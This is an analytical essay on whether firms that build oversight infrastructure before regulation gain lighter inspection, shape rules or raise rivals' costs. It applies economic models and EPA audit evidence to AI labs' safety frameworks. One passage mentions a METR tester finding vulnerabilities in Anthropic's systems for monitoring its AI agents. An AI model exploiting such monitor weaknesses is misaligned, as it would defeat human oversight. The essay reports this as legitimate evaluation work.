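# Does building oversight infrastructure early change how AI labs and regulators relate?

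## What is early oversight infrastructure, and what could it change?

Firms that make risky products sometimes build the means of checking them before any law requires it. A company hires testers, records what they find and lets outsiders review the results, all at its own expense, while its rivals may spend nothing. Some years later, a legislature requires the whole industry to do something similar and assigns a regulator to enforce it. Inspectors may then trust the company that moved first and leave it alone, or the new rules may closely resemble its own procedures. The company may also get no benefit from having started early.

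Oversight infrastructure means the staff, tests, records, access arrangements and outside reviewers that let someone check whether a firm's products or conduct are safe. A mandate is a legal duty to do what was previously voluntary. An early mover is a firm that builds oversight infrastructure before a mandate exists.

A drug maker's oversight infrastructure might be a laboratory that tests each batch of a serum for strength and contamination before it leaves the factory. A bank's might be a statistical model of its own losses, and analysts who compare the model's forecasts with the actual losses. In artificial intelligence, outside testers have begun to work inside the companies. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had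 found several new vulnerabilities.

Some of this infrastructure lets outsiders check very little. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products. When a developer does give assessors access to its files, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can heavily influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. They would prefer something closer to a financial audit, with an auditor independent of the developer examining confidential material and checking the developer's safety claims against a standard.

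### Frontier safety frameworks

The best-known piece of early oversight infrastructure in AI is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its most advanced models for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of these plans as "if-then commitments", in which the developer commits to a stated response if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Amazon's framework, for example, covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research. The developer tries to draw out everything the model can do and compares the results with its thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), possible responses range from tighter security and restricted access to a pause in development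 or deployment. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

Companies began voluntarily publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do so, and four more joined later. By late 2025, at least twelve had published or announced one.

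### Lighter inspection, heavier inspection, or neither

Under cooperative regulation, a regulator relies on a firm's own checks and inspects it less if it behaves well, while keeping penalties in reserve. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, describes inspectors who already worked this way. They visited "good" firms rarely, overlooked trivial breaches and allowed generous time for repairs, but they enforced the rules to the letter against "bad" firms.

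A California manufacturer persuaded the local air pollution agency that using a thicker oil in its rolling mill would cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the legally required scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas. The firm saved millions of dollars. Scholz built a small model around this case and another in which a firm and an agency fought in court for years. The model uses illustrative figures for the pollution removed each year and the firm's yearly cost.

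| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces the letter of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Voluntary compliance: 100 tons, $2 million | Harassment: 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | Opportunism: 50 tons, $1 million | Legal battles: 75 tons, $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the agency removes more pollution by being strict and the firm pays less by evading. A single encounter therefore ends in legal battles, with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both sides would prefer 100 tons and $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm and an agency that expect to keep meeting can escape it by cooperating, provided each punishes cheating and forgives once the other side cooperates again.

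The table also shows why light inspection is weak evidence of cooperative regulation. An outsider who knows only that the agency waived the scrubber cannot tell voluntary compliance from opportunism unless someone measures the emissions. Showing that regulation is cooperative therefore takes evidence that the regulator eases off, that the firm's actual safety record stays good, and that penalties return when the firm stops complying. All three are needed.

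Early oversight can also bring closer scrutiny, because testing leaves a written record of faults. A developer that has let METR attack its monitoring systems has a list of vulnerabilities that a regulator could request, which a developer that allowed no testing would not have. The harassment cell in Scholz's table describes a similar outcome, where a firm pays for a cleaner process and the agency then requires a scrubber as well. If this happens with AI oversight, inspections or penalties should rise after a firm discloses its own test results, compared with similar firms that disclosed nothing.

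Building oversight infrastructure early may also have no effect. Inspectors would then treat early and late movers alike, and the early movers' example would not change the rules. Scholz notes that after a well-publicised catastrophe, agencies under public pressure tend to crack down on every firm regardless of past cooperation, so a company can lose a regulator's goodwill because of another company's accident.

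### When a firm's practice becomes the rule

Standards influence occurs when a regulator writes a firm's existing practice into a rule, whether or not this harms the public. Similarity between the practice and the rule is some evidence of influence, but good evidence would trace the wording from the firm's documents into the regulator's drafts and show that the regulator had other options.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, reproduces an unusually frank account of how this happens. A corporate official spent about nine months turning the company's internal design and operating practices into a 300-page draft regulation that included a preamble and technical data. The company gave it to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) well before the agency began writing its own rule, and the official thought it had "a tremendous impact". The account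 doesn't show whether the rule was bad, since the company may have known more than anybody else about running its plant safely.

A firm may also try to forestall regulation by self-regulating just enough that a stricter law never passes. Forestalling is harder to observe than standards influence, since researchers would need evidence that legislators were ready to act and held back because of what the firms had done.

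### Capture

Regulatory capture is a stronger charge. It means that regulation repeatedly shifts from serving the public interest towards serving the regulated industry. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

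The benefit Stigler emphasized most was control over entry. An industry that wins a cash subsidy has to share it with the newcomers the money attracts, so a politically strong industry would rather keep them out. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. A costly testing requirement that an established early mover already meets could likewise keep out newcomers that do not meet it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape AI rules in their own favour for much the same reason.

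Stigler also thought that one should infer a regulation's purpose from who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss (2014) attack this method in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* because any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some. Carpenter also has a mathematical proof that the inference from winners to purpose fails. Their example is the American limit on cotton dust in workplaces. Once the large textile firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the rule could also have lasted because American law is hard to change or because the public liked it.

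Carpenter and Moss would accept a claim of capture only with evidence on three points. The claimant must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. Policy must have moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The industry must also have intended that shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, abolishing the rules or replacing them wholesale would serve the public better. Capture does not always produce barriers to entry. In what they call corrosive capture, the industry gets weaker rules or enforcement than would best serve the public interest.

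*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls this definition exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss concede that it may miss real cases, and even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they think comes closest, does not fully meet it. But a looser test would be worse for judging early movers. A firm will nearly always approve of a rule it already obeys, so if industry approval were enough, nearly every case in which an early mover's practice became law would count as capture.

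*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later economic models of how influence reaches officials, including the revolving door (people moving between government and industry jobs), coercive pressure on regulators, and lobbying with information. Lobbying with information is the most relevant to oversight infrastructure, because tests and records are the kind of information that regulators lack.

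Wagner calls one form of this information capture, the use of excessive information to gain control over a rule. American agencies must consider everything anyone submits, and nothing requires submissions to be brief. As the technical detail piles up, public interest groups run out of money and experts and drop out, leaving the agency to deal only with industry. This can happen even to officials who are determined to resist it, and even when firms don't intend to manipulate anyone. Wagner cites a preliminary study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants, which counted the recorded contacts before the agency published each proposal. Industry averaged 153 per rule, state and local regulators 9, and public interest groups 0.7. After publication, the agency made an average of more than ten changes that weakened each rule and two that strengthened it. These figures fit Wagner's account, but they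 don't show which of the weakening changes were mistakes.

In a wider sense, information capture can happen without a flood of paper, when a regulator depends so heavily on industry's data, methods and experts that it comes to see the problem as industry does. In an interview with ProMarket, the legal scholar James Kwak describes a related idea, "cultural capture", in which industry sways regulators through prestige and other non-material influence. One possible test for dependence on industry's information is whether the regulator can reach a conclusion that industry's own data and methods would not have given it, and whether it ever does.

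### Why several outcomes can arrive together

The same company can receive fewer inspections, which benefits the public, and see its manual become law, which harms the public. These outcomes share some causes. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argue in *Tripartism* that the features of regulation that help cooperation develop, such as repeated dealings and room for discretion, often encourage capture as well.

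Scholz's table can illustrate the mechanism. Call the agency's four results T (125 tons, from being strict with a compliant firm), R (100, from mutual cooperation), P (75, from legal battles) and S (50, from trusting a cheat). Let δ be the weight that each side puts on the next encounter, which is lower if the future matters less to it or if the two may never meet again. Cooperation between players who answer like with like is stable if

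δ > (T − R)/(T − P) and δ > (T − R)/(R − S).

With these numbers, both fractions equal one half, and calculating them from the firm's costs gives the same result. If the agency begins to share the firm's interests, harassing an honest firm becomes less attractive, so T falls. If T falls to 110, the fractions drop to about 0.29 and 0.2, and cooperation becomes easier to sustain. But the agency also minds cheating less, so S rises. If S rises above 75, the agency would rather tolerate evasion than fight it, and the firm can go back to paying $1 million for 50 tons.

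The usual remedies for regulatory capture are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion, but Ayres and Braithwaite think these measures inhibit cooperation as well as capture. They would instead let public interest groups take part in the dealings between firm and agency. They describe their case for this as purely theoretical.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing how regulators treat early movers with how they treat everyone else may not show what is gained by moving early, because early movers also tend to be larger, richer and better known to the regulator. Any of these differences could affect how officials treat them.

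In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, half are large. The agency visits large firms twice a year and small ones four times, because large firms have compliance staff who answer its letters. Whether a firm built a testing laboratory early doesn't affect how often the agency visits. But 40 of the large firms built one early, compared with only 10 of the small ones, so early movers average 2.4 visits a year and the rest average 3.6. Building a laboratory early therefore appears to cut visits by a third, even though it has no effect on them. If the agency visited large firms more often than small ones, building a laboratory early would appear to increase visits.

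The AI industry loosely follows this pattern. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all published frameworks, while METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI and 01.AI among the companies that had made the Seoul commitments but had not yet published one. However, Magic, a small start-up, has also published a framework.

Comparing firms of equal size would help, but it would not remove differences in how willing firms are to obey rules. Scholz repeats an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked in the American price-control office during the Second World War, that about 20 percent of firms will obey any rule, 5 percent will never obey, and the other 75 percent will probably comply if they believe the 5 percent will be punished. If early movers come mostly from the 20 percent that obey any rule, they would have had clean records and friendly inspectors without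 building anything. Timing also complicates the comparison, because a firm may build its laboratory after hearing that a law is coming or that inspectors have taken an interest in the firm. It is more informative to follow the same firm before and after it builds, alongside similar firms that did not, or to find cases in which a firm moved early for reasons unrelated to its willingness to obey.

It is similarly hard to tell whether an early mover influenced a regulation. The regulation may resemble the early mover's practice because the regulator copied it, or because both took advice from the same engineers. A dated draft, such as the 300 pages the EPA received before it began writing its own, is much better evidence of influence than resemblance is.

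## What do economic models predict for firms that move before the law?

Firms have different reasons for building oversight infrastructure early, and the effect on their regulator should depend on the reason. Economists have modeled several of these reasons, mostly in the context of pollution. In some models, the firm that moves early hopes to avoid a law altogether. In others, it wants a weak law, a lenient inspector, or a law strict enough to hurt its rivals. The models can't show which of these a real firm is after, but they identify the conditions under which each strategy would benefit the firm, and researchers can look for those conditions.

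### Doing enough to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, published in 2000 by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, sets out the standard model of forestalling. The players are an industry and the citizens who would gain from regulating it. The firms first choose how far to clean up voluntarily. The citizens see this choice and decide whether to organise, which is expensive. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule that reflects the pressure from each. If they don't, no rule passes and the voluntary measures stand.

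The firms therefore don't have to match the rule that the citizens could win. They only have to make winning it not worth the trouble. If a strict rule is worth B to the public, organising costs K and the voluntary measures are worth v, the citizens organise only when

B − K > v.

Suppose a strict rule is worth $100 million to the public, organising for it costs $30 million, and a campaign would certainly succeed. The public would net $70 million from a campaign, so voluntary measures worth $70 million are enough to prevent it. Now suppose an accident draws heavy press coverage to the industry. Volunteers and donations arrive unprompted, and organising costs only $10 million. A campaign would now net $90 million, so the voluntary measures must be worth $90 million to prevent it.

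Whether the firm still wants to pay for voluntary measures depends on what the rule would cost it. Suppose each dollar of public benefit costs 50 cents to produce, under the rule or voluntarily. The voluntary measures needed to prevent the rule cost 35 before the accident and 45 after it, and the strict rule would cost the industry 50. A firm that is the whole industry pays both times. But if a small rival would bear a fifth of the rule's cost, the firm's own share is 40. It then pays 35 before the accident but not 45 afterwards, so the law passes. With these numbers, the firm stops trying to prevent the rule once organising costs less than 20.

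In the example, the public is no worse off without the law. It gets 70 from the voluntary measures before the accident, and would have got 70 from the law after paying for the campaign. Lyon makes this argument in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), reasoning that if the industry's efforts fall short, citizens can still use the political resources they have saved to press for more. His example is Responsible Care, the safety programme that American chemical manufacturers created after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The manufacturers' trade association made the programme a condition of membership, which addressed the problem of the small rival that benefits without paying.

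The argument assumes that citizens can tell what the voluntary measures are worth. If they believe the measures are worth 70 when they are really worth 40, they take no action and lose 30. This assumption is a serious weakness when the voluntary measure is oversight infrastructure, whose quality is hard to judge from outside. Brundage and colleagues complain that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information, which suggests that the public could easily make this mistake.

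*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, provides some experimental evidence that firms trying to forestall regulation can reduce support for it. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less keen on stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so a lone early mover should expect less from the strategy than a trade association would. The experiments measured what people wanted from government, not whether legislatures dropped bills as a result.

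### Committing early to get a weaker standard

Sometimes a law is coming whatever the firms do, and only its strictness is undecided. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models this case with two firms that sell products of different quality to buyers who vary in how much they will pay for quality.

If the regulator moves first and sets a minimum quality, the public gains. Both firms improve their products, prices fall and sales rise, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998). The firms' combined profits fall because their products are more alike and they compete harder on price.

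The result changes if the better firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, for example by building a plant that it can't cheaply alter. The regulator then sets a weaker standard, and society is worse off than if the firm could not commit. This happens even though the regulator is honest and wants the best overall result.

The regulator sets a lower minimum when the better firm has already committed to a modest level of quality, because a strict minimum might drive the weaker firm out of business. If the better firm were still free to adjust, it would respond to a strict minimum by improving further, to keep its product distinct. Once committed, it can't do that, so a strict minimum would bring the weaker firm's product close to its own and intensify price competition. In return for giving up a little quality, the better firm faces a worse competing product than a stricter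 rule would have produced.

Lutz and colleagues conclude that long delays between a legislature ordering a new standard and the standard taking effect are dangerous, since firms can use the time to commit. They also find firms exceeding the existing rules before Congress passed an appliance efficiency law in 1987 and tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. But they admit it is hard to tell whether the firms were trying to influence the new standards or just preparing for them.

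The design of some rules creates a similar temptation. Japan's Top Runner programme bases the future minimum for all manufacturers on the most efficient product on the market, so the leading manufacturer can reduce its own future obligations by improving less today. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, describes the general problem as the ratchet effect: if a regulator tightens a rule whenever firms find a cheaper way to meet it, firms have a reason not to look for one. Analysts have accused American carmakers of delaying emission standards in the 1970s by deliberately developing the technology slowly.

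It is uncertain how far this applies to oversight. The effect in the model of Lutz and colleagues depends on price competition between products whose quality buyers can see, and few customers choose a product for its maker's audit arrangements. But the basic danger seems more general. A respected firm could settle on a modest programme, and a regulator could then come to see anything stricter as impractical.

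A weak standard could also reduce safety, not just fail to improve it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be without regulation. The regulator moves first in this model, so it doesn't show what happens when a firm moves before the law, but it gives a reason to worry about what could happen if an early mover asked for a weak rule.

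### Two opposite things that early effort could signal

Firms know what compliance costs them, but regulators rarely do. Economists call an action a signal if only some kinds of firm would find it worthwhile, so that taking it reveals this kind of private knowledge. Models that treat self-regulation as a signal make different predictions about which firms will self-regulate.

In one model, the regulator goes easier on firms for which compliance is expensive, because treating them strictly does more economic damage. Every firm has a reason to claim hardship, so the regulator can't rely on the claim alone. If lenient treatment would eventually save a high-cost firm 30 and a low-cost firm 5, and a voluntary programme today costs them 20 and 8 respectively, only the high-cost firm gains by setting one up. A regulator who sees the programme can infer that the firm will struggle under the law,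 and treats it leniently. In this model, the firms that self-regulate early are the ones that find compliance hardest, and their performance may get worse once the law takes effect.

Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume that self-regulation can still prevent the law and that, if it passes, regulators have discretion in enforcing it. A later version of the paper, Maxwell's *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, sets out the choice this gives a firm with low compliance costs. The firm can do about as much as everyone else, which somewhat reduces the risk of a law and keeps open the chance of flexible treatment. Or it can do a great deal, which reduces the risk further but reveals its low costs, so the regulator knows to be strict with it if the law passes anyway.

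Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cost the low-cost firm 20 under flexible enforcement and 50 under strict enforcement. If the firm blends in, the chance of a law is 60 percent and enforcement would be flexible, so its expected cost is 0.6 × 20 = 12. A conspicuous programme costs 5 and would bring strict enforcement if a law passed. If the programme cuts the chance of a law to 40 percent, the firm's expected cost is 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 25, and it does better blending in. If the programme cuts the chance to 10 percent, the expected cost is 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 10, and the firm does better running the programme. A capable firm therefore shows what it can do only when this makes a law much less likely, and blends in when a law looks certain.

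In one version, the regulator learns from a firm's early effort that the firm has a lot to gain from leniency, while in the other it learns that the firm can cope with strict regulation. An AI developer's large testing team could support either conclusion.

Both versions also differ from the cooperative regulation Scholz described, where inspectors ease off because a firm has behaved well. Lyon and Maxwell's regulator treats good behaviour as evidence that it can demand more, which is the harassment cell in Scholz's table. If the regulator could commit to not doing this, a low-cost firm would have no reason to hide its low costs. Researchers can use inspection records to measure whether real regulators reward or punish firms that police themselves.

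### Raising rivals' costs

Some early movers want a strict mandate because it will cost their competitors more than it costs them. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's 1983 paper "Raising Rivals' Costs" mentions regulation as one way to do this.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, works out when this can succeed with a government that is honest but poorly informed. Two firms can make the same product with a dirty technology or a more expensive clean one. One firm is better at using the clean technology than the other. Both know what it costs, and the government doesn't. The game then runs as follows:

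1. The efficient firm decides whether to adopt the clean technology before any law requires it.
2. The government sees the decision and revises its estimate of what the clean technology costs.
3. The government decides whether to make the clean technology compulsory.
4. The firms compete under the new rule, or without one.

In one of Denicolò's numerical cases, the clean technology adds an eighth of the highest price any buyer would pay to the efficient firm's unit cost, and three eighths to its rival's. Setting each firm's profit with no rule and no clean technology at 100, profits per period come out like this:

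| | Efficient firm | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the dirty technology | 100 | 100 |
| Efficient firm goes clean alone | 56 | 127 |
| A mandate makes both go clean | 127 | 14 |

Going clean alone lowers the efficient firm's profit by 44, and its rival gains customers. But a mandate raises the efficient firm's profit by 27, even though its costs rise, because the mandate nearly ruins its rival. If moving early brings on the mandate, the move is profitable overall as long as the time after the mandate counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the time before it.

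The strategy also works only if the government would want the mandate if compliance is cheap, would not want it if compliance is expensive, and starts out pessimistic enough that it wouldn't act without new information. If the government already intended to regulate, the firm would gain nothing by signalling.

The signal can also mislead. If the efficient firm cares enough about the future, it will sometimes bluff by adopting the clean technology even when the technology is expensive. Because the government knows this, it responds to an early mover with a mandate only some of the time, but it still sometimes imposes a rule that does more harm than good.

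In a second version of Denicolò's model, the competitor has not yet entered the market. In one numerical example, entry costs 0.100, and the newcomer would earn 0.111 without the rule but about 0.085 with it, so the rule keeps the newcomer out. The incumbent then earns about 0.191 instead of 0.111. This is the barrier to entry that Stigler emphasized, but here a government trying to serve the public creates it.

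Real cases fit the theory fairly well. In 1992 the California Air Resources Board brought in gasoline rules that the industry expected to raise refining costs substantially. The industry association strongly opposed the rules, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the board to base its 1996 standards on that gasoline. The economist J. Brown, whom Denicolò cites, found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened.

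The chemical company DuPont made a similar move over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Its patents had run out and CFCs had become a low-margin commodity. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required producers to halve output by 1999. In 1988, after new evidence of ozone damage, DuPont volunteered to stop production entirely by 1999, and in 1990 governments amended the treaty to phase CFCs out by 2000. DuPont held a substantial lead in substitutes and gained more than any other firm. As Lyon points out in his Regulation article, governments could learn from the company's promise, but not from lobbying, that at least one producer thought it could manage without CFCs. He thinks the environmental benefit probably outweighed any loss of competition. Vaccine makers who welcomed federal licensing in 1902 may have had a similar motive.

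An early mover may also want a mandate simply to get credit for what it has already done. In 2003, an executive of the aluminium company Alcoa, which had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level, told a conference why the firm would testify for compulsory climate legislation. He said it was particularly important that any law handing out emission permits take past reductions into account.

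Puller sets this motive against the ratchet effect. In his model, the regulator announces a standard, firms invest in ways to meet it, the regulator revises the standard based on the results, and the firms then compete. A monopolist invests too little, because success only brings a tighter rule. A firm with competitors may invest more, because the tighter rule also hurts its rivals. The appliance maker Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. Surprisingly, a regulator that can't promise to leave a standard alone may end up with more clean technology than one that can. But the regulator may also avoid a strict rule if it would leave too few firms in the market. In 1998 the US Department of Energy worried that requiring refrigerators to match the efficiency of the best models might raise antitrust problems.

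Firms that control the science can influence regulation without building anything. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) combines a formal model with evidence from American health and safety standards to show how companies obtain stricter standards on their own products by choosing what information to give the regulator. Wagner's concern about information is similar, but here the company is asking for a stricter rule.

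### Frontrunners and laggards

The public can gain from a company that moves early for selfish reasons. Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards* models companies that invest voluntarily to bring about a regulation that keeps others out of the market. The regulator is benevolent and uncertain about compliance costs. The frontrunner's investment gives the regulator a better estimate of those costs and a credible commitment that someone will keep producing under the new rule. These benefits can be worth more to society than the lost competition.

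The model could also explain why forecasts of a regulation's cost often turn out too high. Companies look at what the equipment would cost them and install it only if the cost is low. The costs observed later are therefore the low ones, even if the original forecast was a fair average of the possible costs.

Regulators should be careful about generalising from a frontrunner. In Denicolò's example, the rival's extra cost is three times the efficient firm's, and the efficient firm's actions don't reveal the difference. Similarly, a large AI developer that easily meets a testing requirement has not shown that smaller developers could afford it.

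Urpelainen's and Denicolò's models also support Carpenter and Moss's objection to inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits. In both models, the regulator is trying to serve the public, and the early mover still gets a rule that suits it and burdens its competitors.

### What would count against each model

Some early investment may be unrelated to the law. Customers may prefer careful firms, although Denicolò doubts that this explains much when firms improve production processes that customers never see. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides a language model and the firms that build on it, all of which invest in safety for commercial reasons. In the model, requiring a minimum safety investment from the provider does not reduce their combined investment, though too strict a requirement might drive the provider out of the market. If commercial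 motives are enough to explain early investment, firms should invest just as much where no law is expected.

What an early mover lobbied for is better evidence of which model is right than the order of events alone. A firm trying to forestall regulation would most like no law at all, while a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs should welcome a strict one. A law that follows voluntary action could mean that the firm succeeded in raising its rivals' costs, that it failed to forestall regulation, or that it partly succeeded in forestalling because the law would otherwise have been stricter.

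| Model | Prediction | Fact that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | Firms do more as citizens find it easier to organise, and demand for a law falls | Early movers campaign for a strict mandate, or do no more when the threat of one grows |
| Early commitment | The regulator sets a weaker standard after a leading firm commits | The regulator keeps or tightens its planned standard after the firm commits |
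| Signalling high costs | Firms that find compliance expensive move early and get leniency | Early movers turn out to have the lowest compliance costs |
| Hiding low costs | Capable firms do no more than their peers unless this could prevent a law | Capable firms stand out even when a law is certain, and inspectors are no stricter with them |
| Raising rivals' costs | The early mover supports a strict mandate and gains on its competitors | The early mover opposes the mandate, or competitors comply just as cheaply |
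| Frontrunners and laggards | Early investment brings on a rule that deters new entrants, and gives the regulator a better cost estimate | New firms enter as easily as before, or the regulator ignores the early mover's costs |

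## Do regulators go easier on firms that police themselves?

Some American agencies openly promise lighter inspection to firms that police themselves. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts workplaces from routine inspections if they join a voluntary scheme and keep a comprehensive safety programme and a low injury rate. The EPA promised at the launch of its Environmental Leadership Program not to inspect participants routinely during the pilot. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) describes several such deals and points out how little anyone knows about their effects. OSHA has run its scheme since 1982, but in 2004 congressional auditors found that the agency still lacked the data to assess it fully.

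The best evidence comes from Toffel and Short's study of the EPA's Audit Policy, which made no such promise. The agency introduced the policy in 1995. A facility that discovers it is breaking an environmental law can report this to the EPA within 21 days, fix the problem, usually within 60 days, and take steps to stop it happening again. In return, the EPA reduces or waives the fine and gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeat violations and violations that caused serious harm. It also expects the facility to keep auditing itself, so taking part means committing to oversight infrastructure. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

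The EPA's official position was that auditing does not replace inspections, but its staff disagreed about how to interpret a firm's disclosure of its own violations. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. Disclosure could therefore have led to more inspections or fewer.

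### What happened after firms confessed

Toffel and Short took facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and matched each one that had disclosed with others that had not. The matches were in the same industry and had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The resulting sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed.

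They then compared how the two groups changed, from two years before the disclosure to five years after it. To use invented numbers, if inspections fell from 2.0 to 1.5 a year at plants that disclosed, and from 2.0 to 1.8 at plants that didn't, they would attribute only the extra fall of 0.3 to disclosure. Because this method compares each plant with its own past, lasting differences between plants, such as industry or location, can't produce the result.

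To find out whether facilities deserved lighter inspection, Toffel and Short also counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and ruptured tanks, at the facilities that had to report them. They considered a facility's record clean if it had no citations in the year of disclosure or the two years before.

| Facilities that disclosed | Inspections per year, compared with matches | Accidental releases per year, compared with matches |
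|---|---|---|
| All | 17% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Poor record | No detectable change | No detectable change (estimate: 7% fewer) |

The reward was modest. A plant with a clean record had three inspections instead of about four. Facilities that had averaged 1.7 accidental releases a year had about 0.35 fewer.

Toffel and Short suggest that facilities with poor records may lack the skill to audit themselves properly, so their promises to do so change little. They also considered that inspectors may see a confession as candour from a plant they trust but as a sign of more trouble from one they distrust, since people tend to interpret ambiguous acts in light of what they already believe. Whatever their reasons, inspectors made fewer visits to the plants where releases fell and visited the others as often as before.

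This is fairly good evidence of cooperative regulation, since the EPA eased its scrutiny of facilities that became safer. The study does not test whether the EPA reinstated penalties when a facility relapsed, which is also part of cooperative regulation. It counts against the model in which regulators treat good behaviour as a sign that they can demand more, at least for inspections. The EPA could still have used what it learned to write stricter limits for everyone, which would not show up in inspection counts.

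The main reason to doubt that disclosure caused the fall in releases is that whatever led a facility to disclose when it did may also have reduced its releases. A new manager might repair the tanks, retrain the staff and report an old violation to the EPA, all in the same year. Releases would then fall because of the manager, not the disclosure. The two groups had followed similar trends before the disclosure, which is reassuring, but matching on past records can't rule out a change that happens at the same time as the disclosure. Facilities also report their own releases, so part of the fall could come from reporting less of what they release.

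In the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Toffel and Short (2011) again found that regulators shifted their attention away from firms that disclosed violations, and that those firms improved. They concluded that the reduced scrutiny was warranted. However, neither version covers firms that acted before a law applied to them. The Clean Air Act already bound all of these facilities, and they volunteered only to look for their own violations and disclose them.

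### Small confessions and large threats

Most of the violations that firms disclosed were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared them with violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were more likely to concern reporting and less likely to concern emissions, and more than 90 percent of them were failures of reporting or record-keeping. Pfaff and Sanchirico wonder whether some facilities disclose small violations to distract inspectors from larger ones.

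The fall in accidental releases at facilities with clean records is evidence that they were not policing themselves just for show, since that would not prevent leaks. Some facilities with poor records may have done it for show, but if so, it did not detectably reduce their inspections.

Toffel and Short think disclosure was informative because it was burdensome. The firm had to run an audit system and then give the regulator evidence against itself, which a firm with much to hide would be reluctant to do. Signing a code of conduct is much less demanding. They cite a review of voluntary environmental programmes by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, which found that participants improved no more than non-participants. The EPA has since built an online portal that processes routine disclosures automatically. If Toffel and Short are right, making disclosure easier should also make it less informative.

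Fear of getting caught also seems to encourage firms to disclose violations. In an earlier draft of the study, Toffel and Short (2007) found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when an EPA campaign had targeted them. In one campaign, the agency wrote to small steel mills inviting them to disclose before it and the states increased inspections.

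*Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections encourage disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations in the two years to September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that regulators had caught breaking the law. But regulators often catch companies by inspecting them, so those companies had probably been inspected often too, which could hide an effect. The study also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, so company size could distort simple comparisons too.

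In a 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel returned to the role of threats and examined when facilities keep a promise to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep it if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were less likely to keep it.

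A regulator can therefore undermine self-policing by threatening firms too directly or by withdrawing oversight. If close surveillance helps make firms keep their promises, an agency that stopped inspecting its best firms would remove one reason for their good behaviour. The EPA still carried out about three quarters of the expected inspections even at facilities with clean records.

### Two industries that policed themselves

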